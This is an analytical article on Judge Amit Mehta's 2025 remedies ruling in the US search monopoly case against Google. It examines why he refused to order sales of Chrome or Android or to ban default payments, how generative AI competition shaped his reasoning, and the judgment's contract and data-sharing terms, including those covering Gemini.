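# Judge Mehta's 2025 Google search remedies ruling and its reliance on generative AI competition

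## The Google search case and the evidence on AI chatbots

On 2 September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided what Google must do to remedy its illegal monopoly in internet search. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he declined to include a conditional sale of the Android operating system in the judgment. He also let Google keep paying companies such as Apple to make it the default search engine. But he banned exclusive distribution deals for Google's search engine and for Gemini, its AI chatbot, and ordered Google to share some search data with rivals and supply them with search results and ads. AI matters to the ruling because chatbots such as ChatGPT now answer questions that people used to type into Google. Mehta wrote in the court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), hereafter the Remedies Opinion, that generative AI "changed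 the course of this case". No witness at the 2023 trial had described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 hearing did.

The case began on 20 October 2020, when the US Department of Justice and 11 states sued Google under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 antitrust law. Another 38 states and territories filed a similar suit about two months later, and Mehta heard the two together. Because having a monopoly is not itself illegal under Section 2, the plaintiffs had to prove both that Google had monopoly power in a defined market and that it gained or kept that power through conduct that shut rivals out.

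On 5 August 2024, after a ten-week trial, Mehta held that Google had unlawfully monopolized two markets, which the Congressional Research Service describes in *District Court Holds That Google Unlawfully Monopolizes Online Search* (2024). One was general search services, meaning engines such as Google and Bing that answer queries on any subject from an index of the web. The other was the text ads that such engines sell. But Mehta found that Google lacked monopoly power in the wider market for search advertising of all kinds, and he rejected a claim that it had disadvantaged Microsoft in a tool for managing ad campaigns.

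Google broke the law through its contracts with distributors, the companies that put a search engine in front of users. Its agreements with Apple and Mozilla made Google the default search engine in their browsers. Its licensing agreements with Android phone makers were exclusive in practice. Google also gave phone makers and wireless carriers part of its search advertising revenue under agreements that generally barred them from preloading or promoting a rival.

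### How default deals kept rivals out

Few people change a default, because many do not know there is one and small obstacles put off those who try. Mehta cited a 2025 field experiment in which the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Google users to make Bing, Microsoft's search engine, their desktop default for two weeks. A third of those who took the money kept Bing afterwards, and 64% of those who kept it said it was better than they had expected. People therefore stay with a default partly out of laziness and partly because it keeps them from finding out what the alternative is like.

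Half of all US search queries ran through the defaults that Google's contracts covered. Another 20% came through user-downloaded copies of Chrome, which also defaults to Google, though the plaintiffs did not allege that this default was unlawful.

Every query leaves a record of what the user typed and which result they clicked. In the case, "scale" means the volume of queries and the data they produce. Google uses this data at each stage of search, from choosing which pages to visit and how often to building the index and ranking the results. Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile phones. One of its main ranking systems uses 13 months of click-and-query data, an amount Bing would need 17.5 years to collect. Google's queries were also far more varied. Of 3.7 million distinct phrases searched on the two engines in one week,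 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. A small engine is hurt most on rare ("long-tail") queries, local queries and queries about recent events, because it has received few similar ones.

The process then reinforces itself. Better results attract more users, more users attract advertisers, and the advertising money pays for the next round of default deals. Google's advertising revenue rose from nearly $47 billion in 2014 to more than $146 billion in 2021, and witnesses from the distributors said they could not afford to switch to another search engine. Rivals had little reason to invest in a product they could not get to users. Apple had the means to build its own search engine, but doing so would have put tens of billions of dollars from Google at risk. Google's share of US queries rose from 80% in 2009 to 89.2% in 2020, and its share on mobile was near 95%.

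Mehta saw habit and the feedback between users and quality as features of the search market, not as products of Google's contracts. Many people reach Google by routes that no contract covers, and some would switch back if a phone came with another engine. But on his account, the contracts steered half the country's queries to Google for more than a decade, so these forces worked mostly in its favor. Google objected that nobody had measured how much of its scale came from the illegal deals. Mehta answered that no precedent required such a measurement. He found the causal evidence strong enough to justify making Google share data, but too weak for a breakup.

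### What each side asked for

The remedies hearing ran from 22 April to 9 May 2025, and nearly 50 witnesses testified in person or by deposition. The plaintiffs wanted Google to sell Chrome immediately and, if the other measures failed or Google evaded them, to sell Android later. They asked for a ban on nearly all search-related payments to distributors. They also wanted Google to share its index, user and ads data with rivals, license its results and ads to them, and show users screens for choosing a search engine. Their proposed judgment would last up to ten years. Google proposed a three-year injunction against the exclusive terms and said it had already removed them from its contracts.

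AI was slightly awkward for both sides. The plaintiffs wanted to stop Google from extending its dominance to chatbots, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025) accused Google of having already used its position to stifle AI rivals. That argument required chatbots to be close enough to search to belong in the judgment. But if they were too close, they might already be ending the monopoly without the court's help, so the same filing insisted that AI models do not remove a rival's need for Google's search data. Google argued that chatbots lay outside the markets in which it had broken the law, but also that AI had made search more competitive. It did accept that limits on exclusive deals should cover Gemini and its voice assistant.

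### Chatbots, search engines and grounding

A search engine matches a query against its index of web pages, ranks the matches and returns links. A chatbot runs on a large language model, which predicts the next word or word fragment from the text so far, using patterns learned from huge amounts of text, mostly from public web pages. Several witnesses, including Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told Mehta that the uses of the two only partly overlap. People ask both for information, but they go to chatbots rather than search engines for computer code, new images, brainstorming or company.

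Greg Durrett, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who testified for the plaintiffs, described the weaknesses of a model that works alone. It has no information about events after its training data ends, and retraining takes weeks or months. It does fairly well on subjects that come up often in that data and badly on obscure ones. When it lacks the answer, it may produce a plausible but false one, called a hallucination.

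Grounding reduces these problems by giving the model outside information. The chatbot turns the user's question into a search query, sends it to a search engine, and writes an answer from the results, often with links. This lets it report last night's football score, which is too recent to be in its training data. But its answers can be only as good as the search results it uses, so Google's existing advantage in search is directly relevant to chatbots.

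Microsoft grounds its Copilot chatbot on Bing. Google grounds Gemini with a system called FastSearch, which fetches fewer documents than the full search engine, making it faster but somewhat lower in quality. Outside companies can buy grounding on Google results through its cloud business, but they receive only information drawn from the results, not the ranked list. The Gemini app also gets material from other parts of Google Search that these customers do not.

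Google agreed to supply Meta with search results for grounding but declined OpenAI's request for a grounding partnership. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of product for ChatGPT, testified that quality problems with outside search suppliers had pushed the company into building its own index. He estimated that slightly more than half of what users want from ChatGPT depends on long-tail queries. Bing struggles with those queries because it lacks data, so OpenAI faced much the same shortage.

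### How large the chatbots were in early 2025

Sissie Hsiao, former general manager of the Gemini app, discussed Google's estimate of daily queries as of 28 March 2025. The shares below use the sum of the six figures as the total.

| Chatbot | Estimated daily queries | Share of the six |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion | 71% |
| Meta AI | over 200 million | 12% |
| Gemini | 140 million | 8% |
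| Grok (xAI) | 75 million | 4% |
| DeepSeek | 50 million | 3% |
| Perplexity | 30 million | 2% |

Gemini's 140 million out of roughly 1.7 billion is about 8%, and its actual share was slightly lower because Google's list omitted Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. In December 2024, OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT had about 85% of the US market, Gemini 7%, Claude 3%, and Perplexity and Copilot the rest. The two estimates of ChatGPT's lead differ largely because OpenAI's left out Meta AI, Grok and DeepSeek. Without those three, Google's numbers would give ChatGPT about 88%. The companies' estimates for Gemini were nearly the same. By spring 2025, Google's 90% share of search had not given it a similar position among chatbots.

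Mehta called the AI field highly competitive even though OpenAI had 85% of it. He had treated Google's share of search, which is only a little higher, as evidence of monopoly. He reasoned that the AI market was still changing. Companies kept entering it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, launched its chatbot in December 2024 and had tens of millions of users within a month. Developers could also raise large sums, and OpenAI raised $40 billion at a $300 billion valuation. No developer's model stayed ahead for long. Developers were also getting distribution, as OpenAI did when Apple built ChatGPT into its devices. These are fair reasons to discount a large share in a market barely two years old, but they don't show whether ChatGPT's users would readily switch to a competitor.

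The witnesses on this point had interests in the outcome. Eli Collins of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, called generative AI the most competitive market he had ever worked in, which is what Google wanted Mehta to believe. Turley's agreement carries more weight because he had little to gain from describing a healthy market. He was the plaintiffs' witness, and OpenAI stood to receive Google's data if they won.

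### Were chatbots taking searches from Google?

The best-known evidence that AI chatbots were drawing searches away from Google came from Eddy Cue, Apple's senior vice president of services, who testified on 7 May 2025. According to Courthouse News' *Apple exec testifies AI may replace iPhones in 10 years* (2025), he said that Google searches in Safari, Apple's browser, had fallen in April for the first time ever, after 22 years without a decline, as users turned to AI products. Google's shares dropped 7.51% that day, as MacRumors reported in *Google Disputes Apple VP's Claim of Safari Search Traffic Decline* (2025), and CTV News put the loss in market value at more than $170 billion. Investors had a second reason to worry because Apple was considering more AI search features for Safari, as Fortune (2025) reported. Cue told the court that he did not think existing search engines could challenge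 Google for the Safari default, but that companies such as Perplexity and OpenAI had a chance.

Google replied on its blog that total queries were still growing, including those from Apple's devices and platforms. Both statements can be true, because Cue was talking only about Safari, while Google was counting all searches on Apple devices, including those made in its own app. Some of the missing Safari searches may have moved to that app.

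Cue was Google's witness, and Apple had a great deal of money at stake. It had filed a brief against the payment ban, and the faster AI was reducing Google's dominance, the weaker the case for a ban became. But Apple earns its share of Google's revenue from searches in Safari, so Cue was admitting to a decline in Apple's own business, which companies are reluctant to do. Searches in Safari probably did fall, but the cause is less certain. Mehta wrote in his findings of fact that the decline was "perhaps" due to chatbots, and 57 pages later that it was "likely" due to them. He gave no figure for the size of the decline in either place.

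The evidence on the other side came largely from Google's own employees. In 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model that appear above the ordinary results. Elizabeth Reid, the vice president in charge of Google Search, agreed under questioning that US queries had risen 1.5% to 2% since then. Her answer does not prove that the summaries caused the rise, but it counts against any suggestion that chatbots were draining Google's traffic. It carries some weight because Google's case benefited from the appearance of strong competition. Hsiao testified that Google tracked whether Gemini was taking queries from Search and had found no significant effect. AI had not helped Google's older rivals much either. Microsoft built it into Bing and believed that Bing had closed the quality gap on desktop computers, but no new distributor chose Bing as its default.

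Chatbots were also weak on two kinds of query that are important to a search engine. The first is the navigational query, where someone types the name of a site to get there. Nearly 12% of Google searches are navigational, including the five most frequent, and Dmitry Shevelenko, Perplexity's chief business officer, said they were not a core use of his product. The second is the commercial query, from someone looking to buy something. Hsiao and Cue both testified that chatbots had made little headway there, which protected the searches where advertisers most want to place ads.

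Witnesses expected that to change. Pichai said people would "undoubtedly" bring more commercial questions to AI products, and pointed to the shopping feature ChatGPT had just launched. Cue thought chatbot makers would have to pursue commercial questions too, because there was money in them. At the time of the hearing, the Gemini app carried no ads, and Google wanted to send Gemini users' shopping questions to its search engine, where it could sell ads against them.

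## Why the judge refused a breakup and a ban on default payments

The plaintiffs wanted Google to sell Chrome along with Chromium, the open-source code underneath Chrome and several other browsers. They also wanted to bar Google from releasing a new browser without the court's approval while the judgment was in force. Chrome has been the most widely used browser in the US for a decade, and a new owner could offer its default search placement to a rival of Google.

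Mehta recognized that making Google sell Chrome was milder than a typical breakup, because it would not end the monopoly. Tasneem Chipty, the plaintiffs' economist, predicted that the sale would shift only 7% of the market from Google to rivals. But the plaintiffs had called it a structural remedy from the start, meaning one that changes what a company owns instead of how it behaves. Mehta treated it as one, so it had to pass a stricter test of causation.

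### The Microsoft test and Chrome

The test for a breakup comes from the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court above Mehta's, which ruled on Microsoft's Windows monopoly in 2001. A trial judge had ordered Microsoft to split into an operating system company and an applications company. The appeals court threw out that order, partly because the judge had held no evidentiary hearing on it. It also said that the government can prove a monopolist broke the law by showing only conduct that "reasonably appears capable" of contributing significantly to its power, but needs "a clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the conduct and the monopoly to win a breakup.

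Google argued for a much stricter standard, under which the plaintiffs could get a remedy beyond a ban on the illegal contract terms only if they proved that Google would have lost its monopoly without those terms. Mehta rejected this reading. In the Microsoft case, the appeals court sent the breakup question back for reconsideration even though the trial judge had declined to find that Microsoft would have lost its position but for its illegal acts. The appeals court would have had no reason to do that if such proof were essential. The proof would also be impossible to supply, because it would require working out how search would have developed over a decade without the contracts. Google's own economist, Kevin Murphy, testified that nobody could do this.

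The plaintiffs therefore had to show more than a reasonable inference, but they did not have to prove with certainty what would have happened without the illegal conduct. After two trials, Mehta could not find Google's dominance "sufficiently attributable" to that conduct. He accepted that the exclusive contracts had helped significantly to maintain the monopoly, but he found that Google's lawful advantages had too. It had the best search results, kept innovating, hired well and built a strong brand. He conceded that the contracts had contributed to some of these strengths. This is the weak point in his reasoning, because if illegal conduct helped produce Google's quality, that quality is not a wholly separate, lawful cause, and Mehta did not explain how he weighed the two. But the burden of proof was on the plaintiffs.

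A forced sale of Chrome was also poorly suited to the offense. The plaintiffs' failure to challenge the Chrome default did not by itself defeat the request, because Supreme Court precedent allows judges to order the sale of lawfully acquired property. But forced sales are traditionally a remedy for monopolies built through mergers, and Google had built Chrome itself. In cases without a merger, judges have ordered sales only after concluding that milder measures would probably fail, which the plaintiffs had not shown. A sale would also have reached beyond the US market at issue, since over 80% of Chrome's monthly users live abroad and the plaintiffs did not argue that Google could sell only the American part.

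Finally, Mehta doubted that Chrome would work as well once separated from Google. It relies on Google's systems for sign-in, data storage and security, and on private software connections for functions such as translation, automatic updates and warnings about dangerous sites. Parisa Tabriz, who runs Chrome, expected a new owner to end up with "a shadow of current Chrome" at best. She had an interest in saying so, but the plaintiffs answered only that a buyer could rebuild these systems or get them from Google, which Mehta called a big "if".

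### Android, and the missing AI argument

Under the plaintiffs' proposal, Google would have to sell Android if either monopolized market had not become substantially more competitive after five years, unless it could prove that owning Android had not contributed significantly to the lack of competition. Mehta rejected this in about a page. The plaintiffs had never alleged that Google's ownership of Android harmed competition in search, and a sale would again have effects well beyond the US. They also offered no evidence that a sale was feasible or of how it would affect the market. Even Chipty agreed that the idea "seemed to go too far".

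Mehta did not cite competition from chatbots as a reason for refusing either sale, though some coverage suggests he did. Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition*, for example, mentions both in its headline, and a reader could easily assume that one caused the other. There may be an indirect link, because Mehta faulted the plaintiffs for not showing that milder remedies would fail, and some of those remedies help AI companies. But he did not make that connection himself, and his reasons for refusing the sales do not depend on it.

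The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have now failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. In the most recent, a federal judge in Virginia left Google's advertising technology business intact. Defenders of Mehta's ruling mostly praised it for the same traditional reasons he gave. ITIF's *Breakdown, Not Breakup* (2025), from a technology policy think tank, approved of the stricter causation test and thought a breakup would destroy useful links between Google's businesses. Techdirt's *Judge Mehta's Google Antitrust Remedies* found the ruling more reasonable than expected. It argued that Google's wrongdoing was its exclusive deals, so selling off unrelated businesses would be "pure punishment without purpose".

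### The case for banning payments

Mehta came closer to banning the payments than to ordering a breakup. He called the reasons for a ban sound but declined to impose one. It would have stopped nearly all of Google's search-related payments to distributors, which came to more than $26 billion in 2021. Sridhar Ramaswamy, a co-founder of the failed search engine Neeva, had testified at the first trial that these payments "basically freeze the ecosystem in place". Without them, distributors would have to look elsewhere for money, and rivals would compete to supply it. Apple might even build its own search engine, as Apple executive Eddy Cue did not dispute that Google's money had discouraged the company from doing so. A ban would also deprive Google of some of the revenue that its illegal contracts had brought in.

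Chipty predicted that a ban on default payments could shift 31% of the market to competitors, more than four times her estimate for a sale of Chrome. Mehta found the number too speculative. Chipty had first assumed that distributors would switch to another search engine to keep earning a share of search revenue, but she later acknowledged that they might not do so on "day one". Mehta said he also had other reasons for rejecting the ban.

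### Apple's choice without Google's money

Judge Mehta refused to ban default payments mainly because of how distributors would respond. Google paid Apple an estimated $20 billion worldwide in 2022, and the proposed ban would also have applied worldwide. If Apple kept Google as the Safari default under a ban, Apple would lose that money and Google would save it. Rivals would gain no queries, and Google could spend the savings on further improving its search engine.

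If Apple chose a rival instead, it would probably earn less than before. Some users would switch back to Google, and their searches would earn Apple nothing. The rival could also offer less for the remaining searches, because it would no longer have to beat Google's bid. If, for illustration, 30% of searches went back to Google and the rival paid half as much for each of the others, Apple would get $7 billion.

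Cue testified that Apple would have to stay with Google because its customers would accept nothing else. But if Apple would keep Google without payment, it is hard to see why Google pays $20 billion. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) similarly questions why Google paid so much if rivals had no chance of winning the defaults. Truth on the Market's *Avoiding Misguided Remedies in the Google Search Antitrust Case* (2025), written before the ruling, argues against a ban on the same premise, since a ban would be costly and have no benefit if ending the payments changed nothing.

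The payments probably matter more over ten years than they would on the first day of a ban. Apple had no substitute for Google ready in 2025, so a ban might not have made it switch right away. But while Google keeps paying, Apple has little reason to develop a substitute or help a rival become one. Mehta's account of the dilemma is convincing about the short term, and he said only that a ban would benefit Google "at least in the short term".

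### The harm to browsers and phone makers

Mehta also worried that losing Google's payments would do harm outside search. Eric Muhlheim of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, warned of a downward spiral that could "put Firefox out of business". A remedy meant to weaken Google might then have removed one of Chrome's competitors. Opera, another small browser maker, expected to have less to invest. Samsung said it might have to raise phone prices or drop features, and Verizon and AT&T said they used Google's money to help subsidize phones. Weaker Android phone makers would leave Apple with less competition in the US.

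Mehta admitted that he couldn't predict these harms with any certainty, but he thought the risk was "far from small" and reason enough to refuse. Chipty argued that consumers would gain in the long run as more products appeared, but she couldn't say how long that would take.

Nearly all of these warnings came from companies that Google pays. ProMarket's *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies* (2025) notes that Mehta had rejected the same arguments about browser competition and phone prices when he found Google liable, in part because the evidence for them was thin. His change of position is partly defensible, because Google was trying to justify its exclusive contracts in the first trial, whereas in the second the plaintiffs were asking the court to ban the payments entirely, a bigger shock that calls for more care. But Mehta treated the two sides' forecasts differently. He dismissed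 Chipty's 31% because it rested on doubtful assumptions about distributors, then accepted the distributors' own predictions as sufficient reason not to ban the payments.

### What the Bing experiment can support

To assess harm to consumers, Mehta relied on a field experiment in which economists paid Google users to try Bing. The latest version of that study, *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026), covers 2,354 desktop users recruited from an online survey panel. The economists recorded their searches with a browser extension. They asked one group to choose a default search engine, paid a second group $10 to change theirs for two days, and offered a third group $1, $10 or $25 to switch for two weeks. A control group did none of this.

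Only 1.2% of the Google users who were required to choose a search engine picked Bing. An offer of $1 raised Bing's share among Google users to 31%, but $25 raised it only to 74%. Many people therefore hardly care which engine they use, though some care a great deal. Of those who accepted $10 to use Bing for two days, 46% were still using it two months later. Among those who stayed, 38% said they preferred Bing, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to.

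The economists then used these results to build a model in which about a third of users always ignore their default. When they simulated making Bing the default in every desktop browser, Google's share fell from 89% to 50%. But consumers lost the equivalent of $73 each per year, because inattentive people who strongly preferred Google kept using Bing. Mehta quoted the finding of a "large reduction in consumer surplus" from an earlier version of the paper, and took it as a reason for restraint. Consumer surplus is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

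The simulation supports Mehta less than he thought. All of the simulated change comes from Chrome users, since Microsoft's Edge browser already defaults to Bing. Google owns Chrome and doesn't have to pay anyone for its default, so once Mehta had refused to order a sale, a payment ban would have left Chrome's default as it was. In the January 2025 version, Allcott and colleagues described the scenario as approximating a ban on Google's bidding for the default on Chrome, which makes most sense if someone else owns the browser. The model also leaves out phones and Safari, the subject of Google's largest payments. Inattentive iPhone users would presumably lose something too if Apple chose an engine they disliked, but the $73 does not measure that loss.

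The estimate also excludes any benefit from stronger competition. The U.S. Department of Justice objects that these long-run gains are the whole purpose of the remedy, and the economists acknowledge that they did not model the effects on investment and advertising. They also tested a gentler policy, in which people start with Bing and choose a search engine after two weeks. Google's share fell by 15 points and consumers lost nothing, which suggests that the harm comes from leaving people with a default they never chose.

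### Where AI enters the reasoning

Mehta acknowledged that Google could still pay distributors more than anyone else, which might "blunt the effectiveness" of his other remedies. But he cited competition from generative AI and wrote that letting the payments continue was "more palatable now than when the liability phase concluded".

At the first trial, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had described internet search as the biggest "no fly zone" for Silicon Valley's investors. By 2025, technology companies and investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI products that might threaten search. Mehta judged that AI developers were better placed, financially and technologically, to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, "except perhaps Microsoft". They were also starting to compete for commercial queries. This gave him "hope" that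 Google would not simply outbid them for distribution if they made superior products, and made him reluctant to handicap Google in such a competitive field.

Generative AI made Mehta less worried about the consequences of refusing to ban default payments. He would probably have refused without it, though with more misgivings, because he had already called the risk to distributors reason enough.

Seventeen pages earlier, Mehta had been much less impressed by AI's effect on search. Google had argued that AI was making search more competitive, so ending the exclusive terms would be enough. Mehta answered that AI "has not yet fundamentally altered market dynamics". He pointed to Bing, which as far as he knew had gained no market share from its AI features, and to Neeva, which had built its engine on AI and still failed for lack of distribution. His description of the AI market echoed much of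 Google's defense, as Tech Policy Press' *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google* points out, but he rejected Google's conclusion on this point.

The two passages are consistent because the earlier one describes how AI had affected search so far, while the later one considers what well-funded chatbot companies might do next. A court can also reasonably require stronger evidence of AI competition before forgoing one remedy than another. The prospect of new competition may be enough to justify waiting on a payment ban, which could hurt many companies, but it is a poor reason to forgo data sharing, which poses little risk to distributors.

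The harder problem is Microsoft, which had more money than any AI start-up and, at least on desktop computers, a search engine it thought as good as Google's. By Mehta's own account, that had not been enough to win Bing a new distributor. Microsoft was the best available test of his hope, but he treated it as an exception.

### Could Google outbid AI companies too?

The ruling lets Google pay for the placement of its AI products as well as its search engine, provided the deals are not exclusive. Critics think this allows Google to repeat its old strategy. The U.S. Department of Justice complains that Mehta offered only "hope" against it, and warns that the chance for AI products to break into search may pass before he reconsiders. The states suing Google argue that the company remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's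 *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* argues that the remedies leave the conduct at the center of the case largely untouched.

The size of Google's payments to distributors gives this argument some weight. All of the $40 billion OpenAI raised would have covered about a year and a half of those payments at their 2021 level. Dmitry Shevelenko of Perplexity told the court that "true freedom" would mean distributors picking the best AI product without fear of losing revenue. Perplexity had persuaded Motorola to preload its app on new phones, but not to put it on the home screen or let users call it up by voice.

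Google's defenders reply that its payments don't decide which search engine becomes the default. Lee-Anne Mulholland (2026), in *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, wrote for Google that Apple and Mozilla had testified to choosing its search engine for its quality, and that the company faced intense competition from well-funded start-ups. ITIF puts more weight on the harm a ban would do to third parties and consumers. The best evidence on this side is the growth of ChatGPT, which had passed 100 million daily users by the end of December 2024, the month Apple began building it into its devices. Chatbots can evidently grow without the defaults that Google buys. That makes Mehta's hope more plausible for a popular new product than it would have been for another search engine, but it is less reassuring for smaller developers such as Perplexity, which still need a phone maker's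 help to reach people.

A possible compromise was to let Google keep paying companies to distribute its search engine, but not to make it the default. ProMarket accepts that the rise of AI could in principle justify refusing a ban, but faults Mehta for not considering whether this compromise would have avoided the harms he feared. He raised the idea in a footnote but set it aside because the plaintiffs had not proposed it and he had heard too little expert testimony about the incentives it would create. He said he was prepared to revisit a full ban, or something milder, if his other remedies did not substantially restore competition.

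## What the judgment requires of Google, including for Gemini

Besides limiting Google's contracts, Mehta ordered the company to share data and to supply search results and ads that rivals can show their own users (syndication). AI companies can benefit from all three measures, even though chatbots were outside the two markets that Google had monopolized, so Mehta had to explain how a remedy for search could extend to AI.

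### Why the remedy covers chatbots

Google accepted limits on exclusive deals for Gemini, so the main dispute was over whether companies such as OpenAI could receive Google's data and search results. Google argued that they could not, because chatbots were outside the relevant markets and unconnected to the plaintiffs' theory of how Google had broken the law.

In the Remedies Opinion, Mehta took his answer from a later stage of the Microsoft litigation. That case concerned middleware, software such as the Netscape browser and Java that ran on several operating systems and so threatened to make Windows less important. In 2002 a trial judge ordered Microsoft to disclose technical information to rivals, including makers of server software, which had not counted as middleware when the court found Microsoft liable. The judge asked whether this newer technology could work similarly to middleware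 and whether it had a reasonable possibility of loosening Microsoft's hold on the market. The D.C. Circuit upheld the decision.

Mehta thought chatbots met the same test. Like search engines, they answer questions on almost any subject, and Google's own draft judgment had described them in much the same way. They also threatened Google's position, as Eddy Cue's testimony about Safari had suggested. Google was merging the two technologies through AI Overviews and AI Mode, a newer feature that it expected to become more deeply integrated into Search.

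Google also cited Mehta's 2024 rejection of the plaintiffs' claim that Google's contracts held back technologies they called "search-adjacent", such as that of a company named Branch. But Branch's chief executive had said that its product did not overlap with web search, whereas the evidence "overwhelmingly" showed that chatbots did.

The Microsoft test requires only a reasonable possibility that a new technology will open the market, so Mehta could include chatbots in the judgment while still finding that they had not replaced search engines.

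Mehta entered the binding terms on 5 December 2025 in the *Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). By then the parties disagreed about what counted as a generative AI product. The plaintiffs' definition covered any software that used the technology, including features of Gmail and Google Photos. Google proposed several narrower terms that could have excluded some of its own AI products. Mehta adopted the plaintiffs' wording but added a condition from Google's, that answering "information-seeking prompts across a wide variety of topics" must be among the product's principal functions. He also bound DeepMind to the judgment so that Google could not escape it by moving work to a sister company.

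### Contracts for Search and Gemini

Google may not require a phone maker to take Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or an AI product such as Gemini as a condition of licensing its Play app store or any other app. It may not pay phone makers or wireless carriers to keep out a rival search engine, browser or chatbot. It also may not make payment for one placement depend on another, whether on the same device or a different one. Motorola could, for example, sell Google the search box on one phone and give the same spot on another to Bing without losing Google's payment for the first.

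Apple and browser makers get the same freedom, and their contracts must let them promote rival search engines and chatbots. The rule applies to each device separately, even to two iPhones of the same model. Mehta excluded Google's ChromeOS devices because Chrome is a necessary part of that operating system and the plaintiffs had never challenged those contracts.

Google sought looser rules for AI. Its draft would have stopped it from tying any Google app to Search or Chrome, but the ban for Gemini covered only Search, Chrome and the Play store. Mehta called this a "semantic head fake" in the opinion issued with the judgment. Under the draft, Google could have refused to license Google Maps to a phone maker unless the phone also carried Gemini.

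Google defended the distinction by arguing that Maps and Gemini were not monopoly products, that the AI market was young and competitive, and that Microsoft tied its Copilot chatbot to other applications. Mehta found no evidence for the claim about Microsoft beyond the word of Google's lawyer. Even if it were true, he wrote, the remedy was meant to help others compete, not to keep Google level with its competitors. Google's own draft also weakened its argument, because it already restricted the use of Maps and other non-monopoly products to promote Search.

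Mehta also required Google's agreements with distributors to end within a year, because distributors had usually renewed them without seriously considering an alternative. Google had wanted multi-year deals that distributors could leave each year without a fee, but the plaintiffs feared that Google would discourage distributors from leaving, for instance by raising its payments every year. With a fixed end date, rivals know when to bid, but they still need the money to outbid Google.

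Under the judgment, Google can still pay Samsung to install Gemini and display it prominently. But any such deal must expire within a year, payment for one placement cannot depend on another, and Samsung must remain free to install ChatGPT as well. Google argued that Mehta's earlier description of its 2025 Gemini agreement with Samsung showed that he accepted different rules for AI. Mehta replied that he had described the agreement only to show that his liability ruling was already changing how Google wrote contracts.

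### The data Google must share

The plaintiffs wanted Google to hand over far more data than Mehta ordered, and to keep updating it.

| Data | Plaintiffs' request | Final Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses, duplicates, crawl dates, spam scores and device types | Periodic | Once |
| Quality and popularity scores for web pages | Periodic | None |
| Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things | Periodic | None |
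| User data behind two ranking systems, Glue and RankEmbed | Periodic | At least twice |
| Advertising data | Periodic | None |

The first row comes from Google's search index. It amounts to a list of the pages Google considers worth keeping, with the dates when it first saw and last visited each one. Rivals do not get the pages themselves and must still visit and process them, but the list would save them a great deal of searching. Google cuts about a trillion links to the 100 billion it processes for possible inclusion by removing duplicates.

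Witnesses described an "80–20 problem" in building an index. A company with enough money can fairly soon answer 80% of queries, but the other 20%, the long-tail queries, depend on obscure pages it may not know exist. Nick Turley of OpenAI said the index data would help his company build its own index faster.

Mehta removed the quality scores because Google derives them mostly from the pages and the links between them. Some components depend on user data, but he was unwilling to make Google disclose a whole score, built largely by its engineers, because of a minor part. The popularity score seemed more closely connected to user behavior. Two exhibits suggested that it used data on visits made through Chrome, but the plaintiffs offered no testimony about it. He declined to make Google share the advertising data for lack of evidence that sharing it would increase competition in search ads.

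The user data is more revealing because it records how people in the US interact with Google's results. Glue draws on users' responses to search results, and RankEmbed is a machine-learning model that helps rank pages. Google must share the data used to build and run both, but not the models, its algorithms or its trained language models. The plaintiffs first decide on privacy safeguards with advice from a committee of experts, and Google then has up to six months to put them in place. The court will decide how often Google must share the data, based partly on how useful the data remains after anonymization.

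Google can charge only the marginal cost, or extra expense, of producing and delivering the data. Mehta had no market price to use because nobody appeared to sell such data. Recipients may use the data to improve their products, but only to serve users through a search engine, search ads or an AI product. They cannot sell it or share it with a partner without permission from the committee or the court.

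Google's main economic objection was that sharing would weaken everyone's incentive to innovate. Its economist, Kevin Murphy, argued that Google would invest less if it had to give away the results for ten years, and that rivals would copy Google instead of developing their own methods. Tasneem Chipty replied for the plaintiffs that better rivals would push Google to improve, and that a copy of Google would attract few users.

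Mehta limited the index data to a single snapshot because of the risk of copying. But he doubted that Google would slow down, because it had to spend billions to keep up in what he called the "GenAI arms race", and Gemini and AI Overviews depend on good search. AI competition, which had counted against a payment ban, therefore supported this remedy against Google.

### Can data sharing work while Google keeps paying?

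Mehta wrote that data sharing was more necessary because he had refused to ban payments. Rivals would still have to compete with Google's payments for distribution, so they would need a distinctive product, which they could not build without data. Critics doubt that data can adequately replace stronger measures. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that Mehta and the judge in Google's advertising case both let the company keep its "dangerous competitive weapons". Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases.

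The Bing experiment by Allcott and colleagues gives the critics some support. They estimated that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. In a more speculative calculation, they found that this would shift only about 1% of the market. Mehta replied that the study left out phones, where Bing handles 1.3% of queries and the data might help it more. He also expected smaller search engines to benefit more than Bing.

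That is plausible, but people would still have to try the better engine. ChatGPT, by contrast, already has a large audience but lacks a complete index. Cue told the court that a weak index was "the only thing" keeping AI companies from challenging Google for the Safari default. Apple had reason to favor another remedy because it wanted to keep Google's payments, but Turley's account of OpenAI's difficulties supports Cue's claim. Data sharing is probably more useful to a popular chatbot than to another conventional search engine.

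### Borrowing Google's results and ads

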